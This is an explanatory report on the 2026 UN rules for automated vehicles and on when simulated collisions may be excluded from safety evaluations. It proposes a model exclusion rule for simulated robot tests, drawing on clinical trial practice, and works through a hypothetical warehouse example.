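The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

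Neither text binds a manufacturer by itself yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is therefore around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected wait as roughly one month, which is wrong for this regulation. The Global Technical Regulation depends on national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start writing all or part of it into its own rules after the vote, and a country that finds it can't must tell WP.29 why.

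Both texts rest on a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, defines this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods with pass marks. His remarks are in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

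Therefore, neither a single simulated collision nor its exclusion automatically decides whether a vehicle is approved. The manufacturer has to justify the exclusion as part of a longer argument, which an assessor may reject.

### What a credibility assessment covers

Simulated results count under the new rules only if the simulator meets credibility criteria. A credibility assessment is a documented judgement of whether a simulator is accurate enough for a stated use. It covers the whole toolchain, meaning the simulator together with the vehicle models, sensor models and other programs connected to it. Engineers typically work through five steps:

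1. They state what the toolchain is for and where its limits lie.
2. They record who built it, which version they used and where its input values came from.
3. They verify the software by checking that it solves its own equations correctly. For example, halving the time step should barely change the result.
4. They validate it by comparing its results with physical measurements in the conditions where they plan to use it.
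5. They estimate the remaining error and work out how much it could change the test results.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises changes, dated two weeks before the vote, to the Global Technical Regulation. One of them adds paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, which requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

Validation results can help a developer decide whether to exclude a failure. Suppose a developer brakes a real car 30 times from 60 km/h and finds that the simulated stopping distance is between 0.5 metres too short and 0.8 metres too long. If the car needed another 0.3 metres to avoid a simulated collision, the braking error could explain the collision, so it remains unresolved. The error can't explain a collision in which the car needed another 3 metres. Every pass in which the simulated car stopped with less than 0.5 metres to spare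 is also in doubt, because the real car might have needed more distance.

The documented limits apply to both passes and failures. If the toolchain's scope excludes wet roads, a manufacturer that wants approval for wet roads has to test for them another way.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group that supports the new rules overall, objected that the draft's credibility requirements are extremely prescriptive because some cover the qualifications of individual simulation staff. It also complained that the draft sets no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer can't tell when it has done enough.

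The complaint about staff is only partly persuasive. Well-qualified people can build a bad simulator, but records of how they built it can reveal errors that are hard to see in the results. In the handover experiments by Webster and colleagues, the simulated robot dropped objects too often because the simulator contained placeholder values. A list of where each value came from would have revealed the placeholders before anyone ran a test.

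The missing benchmark is a bigger problem for exclusions. A manufacturer that chooses its own tolerance can use a strict one to reject a simulator's failures as inaccurate and a lenient one to accept the same simulator's passes. An assessor would have to check that the manufacturer used the same tolerance for both.

Other vehicle rules contain similar requirements. A manufacturer can use simulation for approval under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, only if it shows that simulated and physical results correlate in the specific area of use. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance, where the human driver remains responsible throughout. The version in European Union law lists an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

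### Track tests, road tests and disagreements

The wider rules leave many practical questions to a draft guidance document. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027. The document explains the regulations without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises several proposals for its wording that concern what a developer can leave out.

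Under a European Commission proposal, an assessor may use simulation to run confirmatory tests, which check the manufacturer's claims, if the tests are within the toolchain's scope and capability. The scenarios can lie inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. So if a developer excludes a collision because it happened outside the domain, the assessor may still test a similar scenario, for instance to check whether the vehicle detects that it has left the domain.

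Another proposal, from the engineering body SAE, would require a manufacturer seeking approval to find and explain the root cause of any collision involving the automated system during confirmatory testing or the manufacturer's real-world testing. If the system helped to cause the collision, the manufacturer would also have to show how it has addressed the causes. The summary doesn't mention collisions in the manufacturer's own simulations, so a simulated collision would apparently need a root-cause analysis only if it happened in a confirmatory test.

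Another SAE proposal would support weighting rare failures by how often they occur. It treats a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one within the declared design domain. A developer relying on this proposal would need an estimate of how often the failure occurs.

The draft guidance also limits how narrowly a manufacturer can choose its scenarios. The Commission proposed that tests involving other road users should capture a sufficiently broad range of real behaviour relevant to the design domain. It also proposed judging coverage by the surroundings, driving skills, types of scenario and rules of the road, noting in a footnote that no single one of these is enough. For example, a developer could test every type of road without including any pedestrians who hesitate halfway across.

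In May 2026, experts discussed a proposal to include animals in the definition of a road user. They noted that the draft regulation already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some questioned whether a vehicle should have to respond to insects. They postponed the decision. A developer who excludes a simulated collision with a deer therefore can't assume that the rules cover only people.

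None of these summaries describes a procedure for discarding an individual simulated failure or for settling a disagreement between a simulator and a track test. The full regulation and guidance may include one, so a manufacturer should check them before assuming that it may discard a failure.

### Foreseeable and preventable collisions

UN Regulation No. 157 specifies more directly which collisions count. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, according to MarkLines, an automotive information service. Paragraph 5.1.1, in the copy on the legal research site Lexploria, states that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for scenario-based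 testing of automated driving on motorways, relies on the same two conditions.

To decide whether a collision was preventable, an engineer can calculate what a competent driver would have done in the same situation. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing 24 km/h moves into its lane. The automated car is closing the gap at 10 metres a second. For this example, the model driver takes 1.2 seconds to notice and react, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If *v* is the closing speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking, the driver needs a gap of:

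*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 12 + 7.1 = 19.1 metres

If the slower car cuts in more than 19.1 metres ahead, the model driver avoids it and the collision is preventable. At a shorter distance, the collision is unpreventable by this standard. In the table, an automated car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs only 12.1 metres.

| Gap at the cut-in | Model driver | Automated car working as designed |
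|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Avoids the car with 5.9 m to spare | Avoids the car with 12.9 m to spare |
| 15 m | Hits the car at a closing speed of 27 km/h | Avoids the car with 2.9 m to spare |
| 8 m | Hits the car at a closing speed of 36 km/h | Hits the car at a closing speed of 27 km/h |

The 8-metre collision is unpreventable, but it may be realistic. Drivers do cut in that closely, the simulator may have calculated the crash correctly, and a physical car would probably crash too. A developer may have grounds to leave it out of a count of broken requirements. It still belongs in an estimate of how many crashes the vehicles will have, because people in both cars can be hurt even if a careful driver could not have prevented the crash.

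A collision can also be preventable but unrealistic. Suppose a simulator defect makes the other car jump sideways into the lane 25 metres ahead in a single time step. The model driver would avoid it, so a collision would be preventable even though the cut-in was physically impossible. A developer with evidence of the defect could exclude that collision as unrealistic, but not as unpreventable.

The 15-metre case is the most likely to mislead a developer. If the automated car hits the other vehicle in that case, the collision counts as unpreventable under the model. But the car could have stopped with 2.9 metres to spare if it had worked as designed, so something has gone wrong, perhaps a late detection. Paragraph 5.1.1 also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. The model driver's failure to avoid this collision is therefore not enough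 reason to exclude it.

The sentence in paragraph 5.1.1 gives no frequency below which a collision is no longer "reasonably foreseeable". Developers can record real traffic, measure the gaps and speeds at which vehicles cut in, and treat the range they find as foreseeable. That range depends on how much traffic they record, because a short recording will probably miss the rarest cut-ins.

### Objections to the competent driver

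A common objection is that the two driver models in Regulation No. 157 are too simple. They allow only two actions, doing nothing or braking fully once the danger is clear, whereas real drivers also anticipate danger. In the example, a careful driver might see a queue building in the next lane and slow down by 2 metres a second (about 7 km/h) before anyone cut in. She would then need a gap of only 14.2 metres, so she would avoid the collision at 15 metres that is classed as unpreventable under the model. A developer who used the simpler model would therefore excuse an automated car for lacking ordinary foresight.

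Researchers have responded with driver models that include anticipation. Under these models a developer can exclude fewer collisions, but someone still has to decide how much foresight to expect of a competent driver.

The result also depends on the reaction time and braking assumed in the model. If the driver reacts in 1.0 second instead of 1.2, the necessary gap falls from 19.1 to 17.1 metres, and a collision at 18 metres changes from unpreventable to preventable. If the driver reacts in 1.2 seconds but can brake at only 4 metres per second squared because the road is wet, the necessary gap rises to 24.5 metres. A developer could therefore classify many failures as unpreventable by assuming a slightly slower driver or a slightly wetter road.

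The 2026 rules keep the competent driver as a general standard. The draft rules required performance "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that nobody can yet measure this and recommended objective measures for specific scenarios. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should instead explain how they determine and apply the concept of a competent and careful driver. They may compare the vehicle with a model driver, judge its behaviour directly or combine several approaches, with no approach presumed to be better.

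That flexibility makes sense for a city taxi, because a model of emergency braking on a motorway is of little use at a crowded junction. But it also lets a manufacturer try several models and present the one that excuses the most collisions. Requiring the manufacturer to explain its choice helps only if the assessor can find out which other models it tried. The subject is still under discussion, and GlobalAutoRegs lists competent-driver assessments on the agenda of a drafting meeting in The Hague in December 2026.

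The Alliance also objected to the draft's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". It argued that no vehicle can meet an absolute ban, given blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping, and proposed a standard of unreasonable risk instead. The draft partly meets this objection because it bans only collisions that the system causes. A car that brakes at once and still hits someone who cut in 8 metres ahead arguably didn't cause the collision. But the draft acknowledges that causation is complex, and it may be as hard to settle as preventability.

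### European law, ISO 21448 and UL 4600

The European Union has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets these rules and leaves lane-keeping systems to UN Regulation No. 157. The EU regulation's introductory text addresses the criteria that validation results from a virtual toolchain should meet, so European manufacturers had to consider simulator credibility well before the UN rules of 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU rules in March 2026 and added an annex on automated valet parking.

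ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as its makers intended but the design isn't good enough for the situation, for example when a camera can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to discover unknown hazardous scenarios and then reduce the risk from the known ones until it is acceptable.

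A failure seen only in simulation may reveal a hazardous scenario that nobody had identified. If the developer wrongly dismisses the failure, they will consider that scenario safe, and it is less likely to get further attention than if nobody had found it. Under this approach, a developer can accept a real but very rare failure if the remaining risk is low enough. The developer needs evidence of how often the scenario occurs and how severe the harm could be, and the failure stays in the analysis.

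UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, covers the safety case, in which a developer makes claims about safety and supports them with arguments and evidence. An independent assessor reviews the result. The standard sets no pass mark for driving performance. To exclude a failure, the developer would make a separate claim, for example that a collision came from a defect in the simulated map, and offer the repaired map and the repeated run as evidence. This suits individual failures better than a pass mark does, but the outcome depends heavily on how thorough the assessor is.

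The texts therefore give different grounds for excluding a failure, and a developer can't substitute one for another. A collision that is unpreventable under Regulation No. 157 may still reveal a design weakness under ISO 21448. Even a toolchain that passes a credibility assessment can produce a false alarm in one scenario, but the developer would need evidence about that scenario to prove it.

### Other robots

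Factory and service robots fall under machinery law and separate standards. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the workplaces built around them. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as machines that carry people or help them walk. Wheeled warehouse robots usually come under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. All three are safety standards for machines, not methods for judging whether a simulator is accurate.

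The regulations and standards all start with a risk assessment. The manufacturer describes the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, estimates the risks and reduces them. As under the EU Machinery Regulation, described in the first section, a developer therefore cannot exclude a collision, such as one with a visitor in a staff aisle, just by showing that it falls outside the intended use.

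This approach also has no close equivalent of the competent driver. A car developer might call a collision unpreventable if someone steps out ten centimetres ahead of the car. A robot manufacturer has more control over the surroundings and can lower the speed limit, install a barrier or move the shelves, so the same collision is still a reason to reduce the risk.

The industrial standard may, however, give a developer grounds to exclude some simulated contacts. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added limits on force and pressure for robots that work alongside people, which had previously been in a separate document. A light touch within those limits can be acceptable. If a simulation's oracle counts every touch as a failure, some of its failures break no requirement, and the developer can exclude them as wrong verdicts. But the simulator has to calculate the contact force correctly, and the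 flying cans in RoboTwin show how badly a physics engine can get that wrong. Measuring the force on the physical robot would be much better evidence that the contact was harmless.

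## How to write an exclusion rule before testing

Regulations and standards mostly leave developers to justify an exclusion, with little detail on how. Medicine has a more developed practice. Clinical trial researchers sometimes drop patients from the analysis and may be tempted to drop the ones who did badly, so regulators and journals have published guidance on when patients may be excluded.

The model rule proposed below adapts that guidance to simulated robot tests. It is not an established standard. Its clauses on advance planning, passing runs, blinded review and reporting follow clinical practice. The clauses on repairs, severity and reopening are inferred from evidence in the earlier sections.

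### What unplanned exclusions did to clinical trials

*Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials*, a guide to combining the results of several trials, cites a check on 133 cancer trials. In 69% of them, the original researchers had left out between 0.3% and 38% of the patients. Without the roughly 1,800 patients the reviewers put back, the combined results would have favoured the experimental treatments, though usually only slightly. In the soft tissue sarcoma trials, chemotherapy appeared to cut the death rate by 15% with the exclusions and by 10% when the reviewers included everyone they could.

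Excluding even a small share of cases can matter when the event being measured is rare. In a large trial of screening colonoscopy, researchers removed people who turned out to have had bowel cancer before the trial. They removed 0.20% of the people invited for screening and 0.29% of the control group. That difference of 0.09 percentage points is large relative to the reported difference in cancer risk, which was 0.22 points. According to *Looking at randomized trials with the critical eyes of epidemiologists*, the uneven exclusions may have led the trial to understate the effect of screening by nearly a third. The 10,000-run campaign in the second section has the same problem, because its 24 exclusions are 0.24% of the runs but 60% of the failures.

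A clinical trial compares two groups, so mistaken exclusions can partly cancel out if they affect both groups equally. A robot safety evaluation usually has no comparison group, so nothing offsets the drop in the measured failure rate when a failure is wrongly excluded.

Researchers also change their plans without telling readers. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to a widely used checklist for reporting trials, cites two comparisons of published trials with their original plans. In the larger one, 62% of 102 reports had added, dropped or changed a main outcome. None of the 150 reports in the two comparisons mentioned any change. *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses* lists 89 unexplained departures from planned analyses, 12 of which were additional exclusions.

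### Permitted grounds and the evidence for each

Before the first run, the team records the safety requirements, the oracle, the operational design domain, and the versions of the simulator and the robot's software. It also lists the permitted grounds for exclusion and the evidence each one requires. A failure that meets none of these grounds is counted in the evaluation.

Planning of this kind is standard in medicine. *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), which the US Food and Drug Administration published as part of an agreement with Europe and Japan, calls for a written protocol before a trial begins. Only analyses planned in the protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory. The grounds for excluding a robot failure have no clinical equivalent and come from the claims in the first section.

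| Ground | Evidence needed | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The input is physically impossible | A measured limit, a logged value beyond it, and a clean rerun within it | "Nobody would do that" |
| The scenario is outside the design domain | The domain document as it stood before the test, and proof that something keeps the robot out of such conditions | A condition added after the failure |
| The simulator or oracle malfunctioned | A named defect and a successful repair-and-rerun test | "It was a glitch" |
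| The physical robot would behave differently | Physical measurements showing a difference large enough to prevent the failure | General distrust of the simulator |

The team can't exclude a failure for being rare or unpreventable, but it can weight rare failures and report unpreventable ones separately.

The team should state just as plainly what the oracle ignores. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) includes a sample report on a robot that puts an energy bar on a tray. The report defines success by where the bar and tray end up, and notes that collisions with other items did not count as failures. Readers can tell from this that a high success rate is no evidence of safety.

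### The same checks on passing runs

The team applies every check to all runs, whether they passed or failed. If it removes or repairs failed runs affected by a defect, it does the same to passing runs affected by that defect.

The FDA guidance sets four conditions under which researchers can, without risking bias, exclude patients who should never have entered a trial. Each condition has an equivalent in simulation.

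| In a clinical trial | In a simulated campaign |
|---|---|
| Researchers measured the entry criterion before assigning treatments | The error is in the scenario settings, before the robot acts |
| They can detect violations completely objectively | A program can find the error in the log |
| They examine all patients equally closely | The program checks passes as well as failures |
| They exclude every violation they detect | The team removes the affected passes too |

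A simulated worker whose walking speed is set to 15 metres a second can meet all four conditions. Many simulator defects can't meet the first, because they arise during the run and the robot's own behaviour can trigger them. Suppose a clumsy grip makes the physics engine throw objects more often than a careful one. If the team drops every run with a thrown object, it removes many of the runs in which the robot gripped badly, and the robot looks more skilful than it is. For defects that arise during a run, the team should repair the simulator and run the tests again.

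### Repair and rerun

To exclude a failure because of a simulator defect, the team identifies the defect, corrects it, and reruns the case and similar cases. It excludes the failure only if the correction eliminates it and nothing in the robot's intended surroundings could have the same effect as the defect.

The test has six steps:

1. Name the suspected defect and write down how the corrected run should differ.
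2. Draw near neighbours at random from a range fixed in the rule, such as all speeds, distances and times within 10% of the original values.
3. Run the case and its neighbours in the original simulator, then again with only that defect corrected.
4. Check that the failure occurs with the defect and disappears without it.
5. Run some unrelated scenarios to make sure the correction has not changed them.
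6. Look for real conditions that could affect the robot in the same way, and test those too.

A single rerun without the failure would prove little, because an intermittent failure can disappear without any repair. Rerunning both the original and the corrected simulator shows whether the correction made the difference. If the failure does not recur in the original either, the team has not found the cause.

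Almost any repair slightly changes the timing of a run, so the collision may vanish only because the robot now arrives a moment earlier. Testing neighbouring cases also guards against mistaking this for a real fix. If 299 randomly drawn neighbours all pass, the team can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the neighbourhood still fails. If the simulator gives identical results every time, the team has to rely on neighbours because repeating the original case adds no information.

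The sixth step matters because a simulator defect can affect a robot in the same way as a real disturbance, as the rough virtual ground did in tests of the Oz weeding robot. Correcting the ground would have removed the simulated failure but not the robot's fault.

### How LIBERO-MAX handles invalid scenes

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, September 2026), a robot benchmark, follows part of this approach. It tests how well simulated robot arms finish a task when something changes partway through, such as the position of the target or the camera. Each of its 8,000 cases consists of two runs with identical actions up to the point where the change happens in one of them. The changes lowered the success rates of 14 control programs by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points.

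The researchers first checked every scene automatically for unstable physics, unsupported objects, hidden targets and unwanted contacts. They replaced each invalid scene with another of the same category, type of change and setting, which kept the mix of cases the same. They made these replacements before seeing how any control program performed, so they could not choose them to suit a particular program.

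They also repaired failures in building or rendering the scenes "before final scoring". This is a weaker safeguard, because a team can see provisional results before the final scoring. A dated log of repairs would show whether anyone had seen such results before making a repair.

Zhang and colleagues then scored all 8,000 cases for every program, including those in which the robot never got close enough to the object to trigger the change. Removing those cases could make a program look better, even if they seem irrelevant. In the 1,000 camera cases, the program X-VLA reached the trigger point 916 times. Its success rate without a camera change was 68.2% over all 1,000 cases. If the other 84 were all failures, dropping them would have raised the rate to 74.5%.

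An 800-case version of the benchmark counts a missing result as a failure. A safety team could also count a crashed simulation as a failure until it knows the cause.

LIBERO-MAX is an incomplete template for a safety evaluation because it did not measure safety outcomes and the researchers have not finished the human check of whether each task is still possible after the change. Some of the failures may come from impossible tasks. Such failures matter more when estimating how often one robot will fail in use than when comparing programs on the same cases.

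### Who decides, and what they know

Engineers who know the simulator supply the evidence, and two reviewers with no responsibility for the release date decide whether to exclude a run. The reviewers aren't told how many failures the team has counted so far or, where possible, whether the run passed.

*Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* recommends that a trial's senior investigators make the final decision after consulting the trial's oversight committees. They should decide before completing the analysis plan, without influence from the sponsor or any conflict of interest. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites some evidence that interests matter, a study of 190 trials in which the odds of a positive result were about three times as high when authors had financial ties. The study found an association in whole trials, so it doesn't show that the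 ties caused the results or that exclusions played a part.

Clinical reviewers can often work without knowing which treatment a patient received. Robot testers comparing two versions of the software can likewise work without knowing which version is running. In the sample report from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, the evaluator ran each of two control programs 20 times without knowing which was which, and had taken no part in training them.

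When there is only one robot and one version, the team has to hide the outcome instead. It could cut each recording and log just before the possible collision, mix failures with passes, and ask the reviewers whether the run was valid up to that point. This resembles clinical reviews in which assessors see only an extract from a patient's records. If the dispute is about the oracle, the reviewers could watch the whole recording without seeing its verdict and say whether the robot touched anyone.

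Hiding the outcome from reviewers won't always work. A reviewer who sees a worker step out a metre ahead of a fast robot can guess what happened next, and a recording that stops before impact won't show a defect that occurs at impact. Hiding the outcome is also less important when the evidence is objective. Reviewers are unlikely to disagree about a logged walking speed of 15 metres a second, so the team can reserve it for matters of judgement.

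The team could also measure the reviewers' dismissal rate by mixing in some failures that the physical robot has already reproduced.

### Doubtful cases and severe harm

If the reviewers disagree or the evidence is incomplete, the team keeps the failure in the count and marks it as unresolved. The more severe the possible harm, the more evidence an exclusion needs.

Counting unresolved failures gives the team a reason to finish investigating them.

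Clinical trials offer a partial precedent for requiring stronger evidence to exclude a failure than to keep it. According to the FDA guidance, researchers generally need stronger evidence to stop a trial early because a treatment works than because it may be unsafe. The FDA also asks them to report all adverse events, whether or not they think the treatment caused them. Neither practice sets thresholds for robot failures, so the ones below are only a suggestion.

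| Worst plausible harm | Minimum evidence for excluding a defect |
|---|---|
| Damage to goods, no injury | 59 clean neighbours, which limits the remaining failure rate to 5% |
| Temporary injury | 299 clean neighbours, which limits it to 1% |
| Permanent injury or death | 299 clean neighbours, a relevant test on the physical robot, and a third reviewer from outside the company |

The team should judge severity by what could happen in the neighbouring scenarios as well as what happened in the recorded run. A robot that brushed a worker's sleeve might have pinned her against a shelf if she had stepped out slightly later.

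### Reopening exclusions and changing the rule

The team reconsiders an exclusion when the robot's software, the simulator or the site changes, or when field data contain a similar event. If the team changes the rule after seeing results, it labels the change and reports the outcome under both the original and the changed rule.

An exclusion depends on facts that may stop being true. Grip measurements from one warehouse don't apply to another with a polished floor, and a new detector may miss a person the old one recognised. If the team stores the scenario, settings and random seed for each excluded failure, it can rerun them all automatically with every software release. Field data should include every case where a supervisor pressed the stop button. If new evidence contradicts the reason for an exclusion, the team puts the failure back in the count immediately.

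Changes to the rule itself need a different safeguard. Under the FDA guidance, researchers who change a trial's entry criteria must do so in a protocol amendment, without finding out which patients received which treatment. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask authors to report important changes made after a trial began, with reasons, and to distinguish planned analyses from later ones. A robot team should likewise record the date of each change, the reason for it, and which results its members had already seen.

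### Four failures in the warehouse

In a hypothetical example, the warehouse team runs 10,000 simulated tests of a robot that travels at 2 metres a second and normally needs 0.8 metres to stop. The team records four collisions, each of which looks unrealistic to at least one member.

In the first collision, the worker sinks through the floor to her waist, and the robot does not recognise her as a person and hits her. An engineer finds a gap between two tiles of the simulated floor. The team runs the case and 299 similar ones with the gap, and the robot hits her in 212 of the 300 runs. With the gap closed, the robot stops every time. A worker kneeling to pick up a box might produce similar sensor readings, so the team also tests a kneeling worker in simulation and a kneeling dummy in the test hall. The robot stops for both in every trial. The two reviewers and an outside reviewer agree to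 exclude the collision.

The team then searches the logs and finds that workers also sank through the gap in 149 passing runs. It reruns all of these with the gap closed, and two now end in collisions, both of which count in the evaluation. In both, the worker steps out only 0.7 metres ahead of the robot, too close for it to stop. In the original runs, she had dropped completely below the floor, and the robot had driven over the spot without touching her.

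The second collision happens on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.15. The worker steps out 0.9 metres ahead, and the robot hits her at 1.6 metres a second. An engineer correctly objects that no floor in the warehouse is that slippery, since the lowest of 200 measurements is 0.35. The team reruns the test with a coefficient of 0.35. The robot now needs 0.98 metres to stop, so it still hits the worker, at about 0.75 metres a second. The collision stays in the count because it also happens with realistic friction.

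In the third failure, the robot's lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, reports an obstacle in an empty aisle, and the robot swerves into a shelf. The false reading comes from two overlapping panels in the simulated shelf. When the team separates them, the collision disappears in the original case and all neighbouring cases. However, reflective surfaces can also produce false readings on a real lidar, and the test hall has none of the film-wrapped pallets that fill the warehouse. The team can't yet tell whether the physical robot would get similar false readings, so the collision remains unresolved and counts in the safety evaluation.

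In the fourth case, the motion planner takes half a second to respond because other programs are overloading the simulation computer. The robot travels another metre on its old path and hits a worker. The collision doesn't happen on a faster computer. But the physical robot runs the same planner, and the team measures delays of up to 0.6 seconds when its onboard computer is busy. When the team delays the planner on purpose, the robot keeps driving instead of braking. The collision stays in the safety evaluation because this is a fault in the robot's software.

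The main parts of the four log entries would look like this:

| | Sinking worker | Low friction | Phantom lidar return | Planner timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed ground | Simulator defect | Impossible input | Simulator defect | Simulator defect |
| Main evidence | 212 collisions in 300 runs before repair, none after; robot stops for kneeling people | Lowest measured value is 0.35; collision persists there | No collisions after repair; no lidar data from wrapped pallets | Onboard delays reach 0.6 seconds; robot doesn't brake |
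| Affected passes | 149 rerun, 2 failed | 60 rerun at 0.35, none failed | 35 rerun, none failed | 12 kept, because such delays can happen |
| Decision | Excluded | Counted | Unresolved, counted | Counted |
| Next step | Reopen if the person detector changes | Lower the speed limit and retest | Record lidar data in the warehouse | Make the robot brake when a plan is late, then retest |

Each entry would also include the date, the software versions, the reviewers' names, and the files needed to repeat the run. If the team fixes the planner, the collision still counts against the version the team tested, and the new version needs its own results.

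### Reporting both results

> The safety report gives the failure rate with and without exclusions, and lists every excluded failure with the reason.

The FDA guidance asks researchers to account for every patient who entered a trial and document every reason for exclusion. If they had no plan for extreme values, they should analyse the data with and without them and discuss the difference. *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* similarly suggests repeating the analysis with the opposite decision about exclusion.

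The warehouse team would report the first three rows below. The last row shows what it would have reported if it had dismissed all four collisions and ignored the passes. The bounds assume that the scenarios are a random sample of real use.

| How the team counts | Failures in 10,000 runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| As first recorded, with no exclusions | 4 | 9.2 in 10,000 |
| Under the rule | 5 | 10.5 in 10,000 |
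| Under the rule, without the unresolved collision | 4 | 9.2 in 10,000 |
| All four dismissed, passes ignored | 0 | 3.0 in 10,000 |

The rule raises the failure count from four to five because the repair removed one false alarm and exposed two hidden failures. The total stays at 10,000 because the team reran the affected tests instead of dropping them. A team that drops runs should restore both the passes and the failures when it calculates the result without exclusions. *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis* recommends the same approach for excluded patients, adding them back to the total as well as adding their events to the count.

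### Defects that nobody foresaw

A team can't list every simulator defect before testing, and it doesn't need to. The rule specifies what evidence is needed to blame a failure on a defect, and the repair-and-rerun test works the same way for a gap in the floor as for an error that nobody has seen before. Similarly, the FDA guidance lets clinical researchers postpone detailed decisions about irregularities until a blinded review at the end of the trial, provided the protocol includes this plan.

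The objection to changing an exclusion rule after testing is stronger when the team adds an entirely new ground for exclusion, because people who have already seen the failures may write it to fit the ones they want to remove. Labelling the change alerts readers to this problem but doesn't solve it. The team should apply the new ground to every run, treat the result as provisional, and test the new ground on a fresh set of scenarios before relying on it.

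Some simulators also make the repair test impossible. If a world model generates the test as video, an engineer may be unable to isolate the part of the neural network that made a worker appear from nowhere. Under the rule, the team can't exclude that failure as a simulator defect. It would have to rebuild the scenario in another simulator where it can investigate the cause, or test it on the physical robot. The rule may therefore keep some false alarms in the count, which is a disadvantage.

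### The cost of a full review

Under the rule, developers need to investigate only the simulated failures they want to exclude, though some will still object that they lack the resources to investigate every failure. The rest stay in the count without further work. Failures with the same suspected cause can share a repair, but the team must rerun each one in case some have a second cause. The reruns are fairly quick. At 30 seconds a run, testing one case and 299 neighbours with and without a defect takes about five hours of computer time.

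Better statistics can free up some of the budget. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential method for comparing robot control programs, in which testers analyse results as they arrive and can stop once they have enough evidence. It also uses measures more informative than success or failure, which further reduces the number of trials. The method was not designed for reviewing exclusions, and a team that can decide on exclusions while watching the running result can influence when testing stops. The team should therefore decide whether to exclude each run before adding it to the total.

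Reviewing the passes is harder because people can watch only a sample, although programs can check all of them for known defects. If reviewers watch 299 random passes and find no hidden failures, up to 1% of all passes could still be hidden failures. In a campaign with 9,960 passes, that is about 100, far more than the 40 failures recorded in the second section's campaign. The team will find more hidden failures by choosing passes in which the robot nearly failed or its neural network was uncertain. It also needs a random sample, because it can't use the selected passes to estimate how many failures remain hidden.
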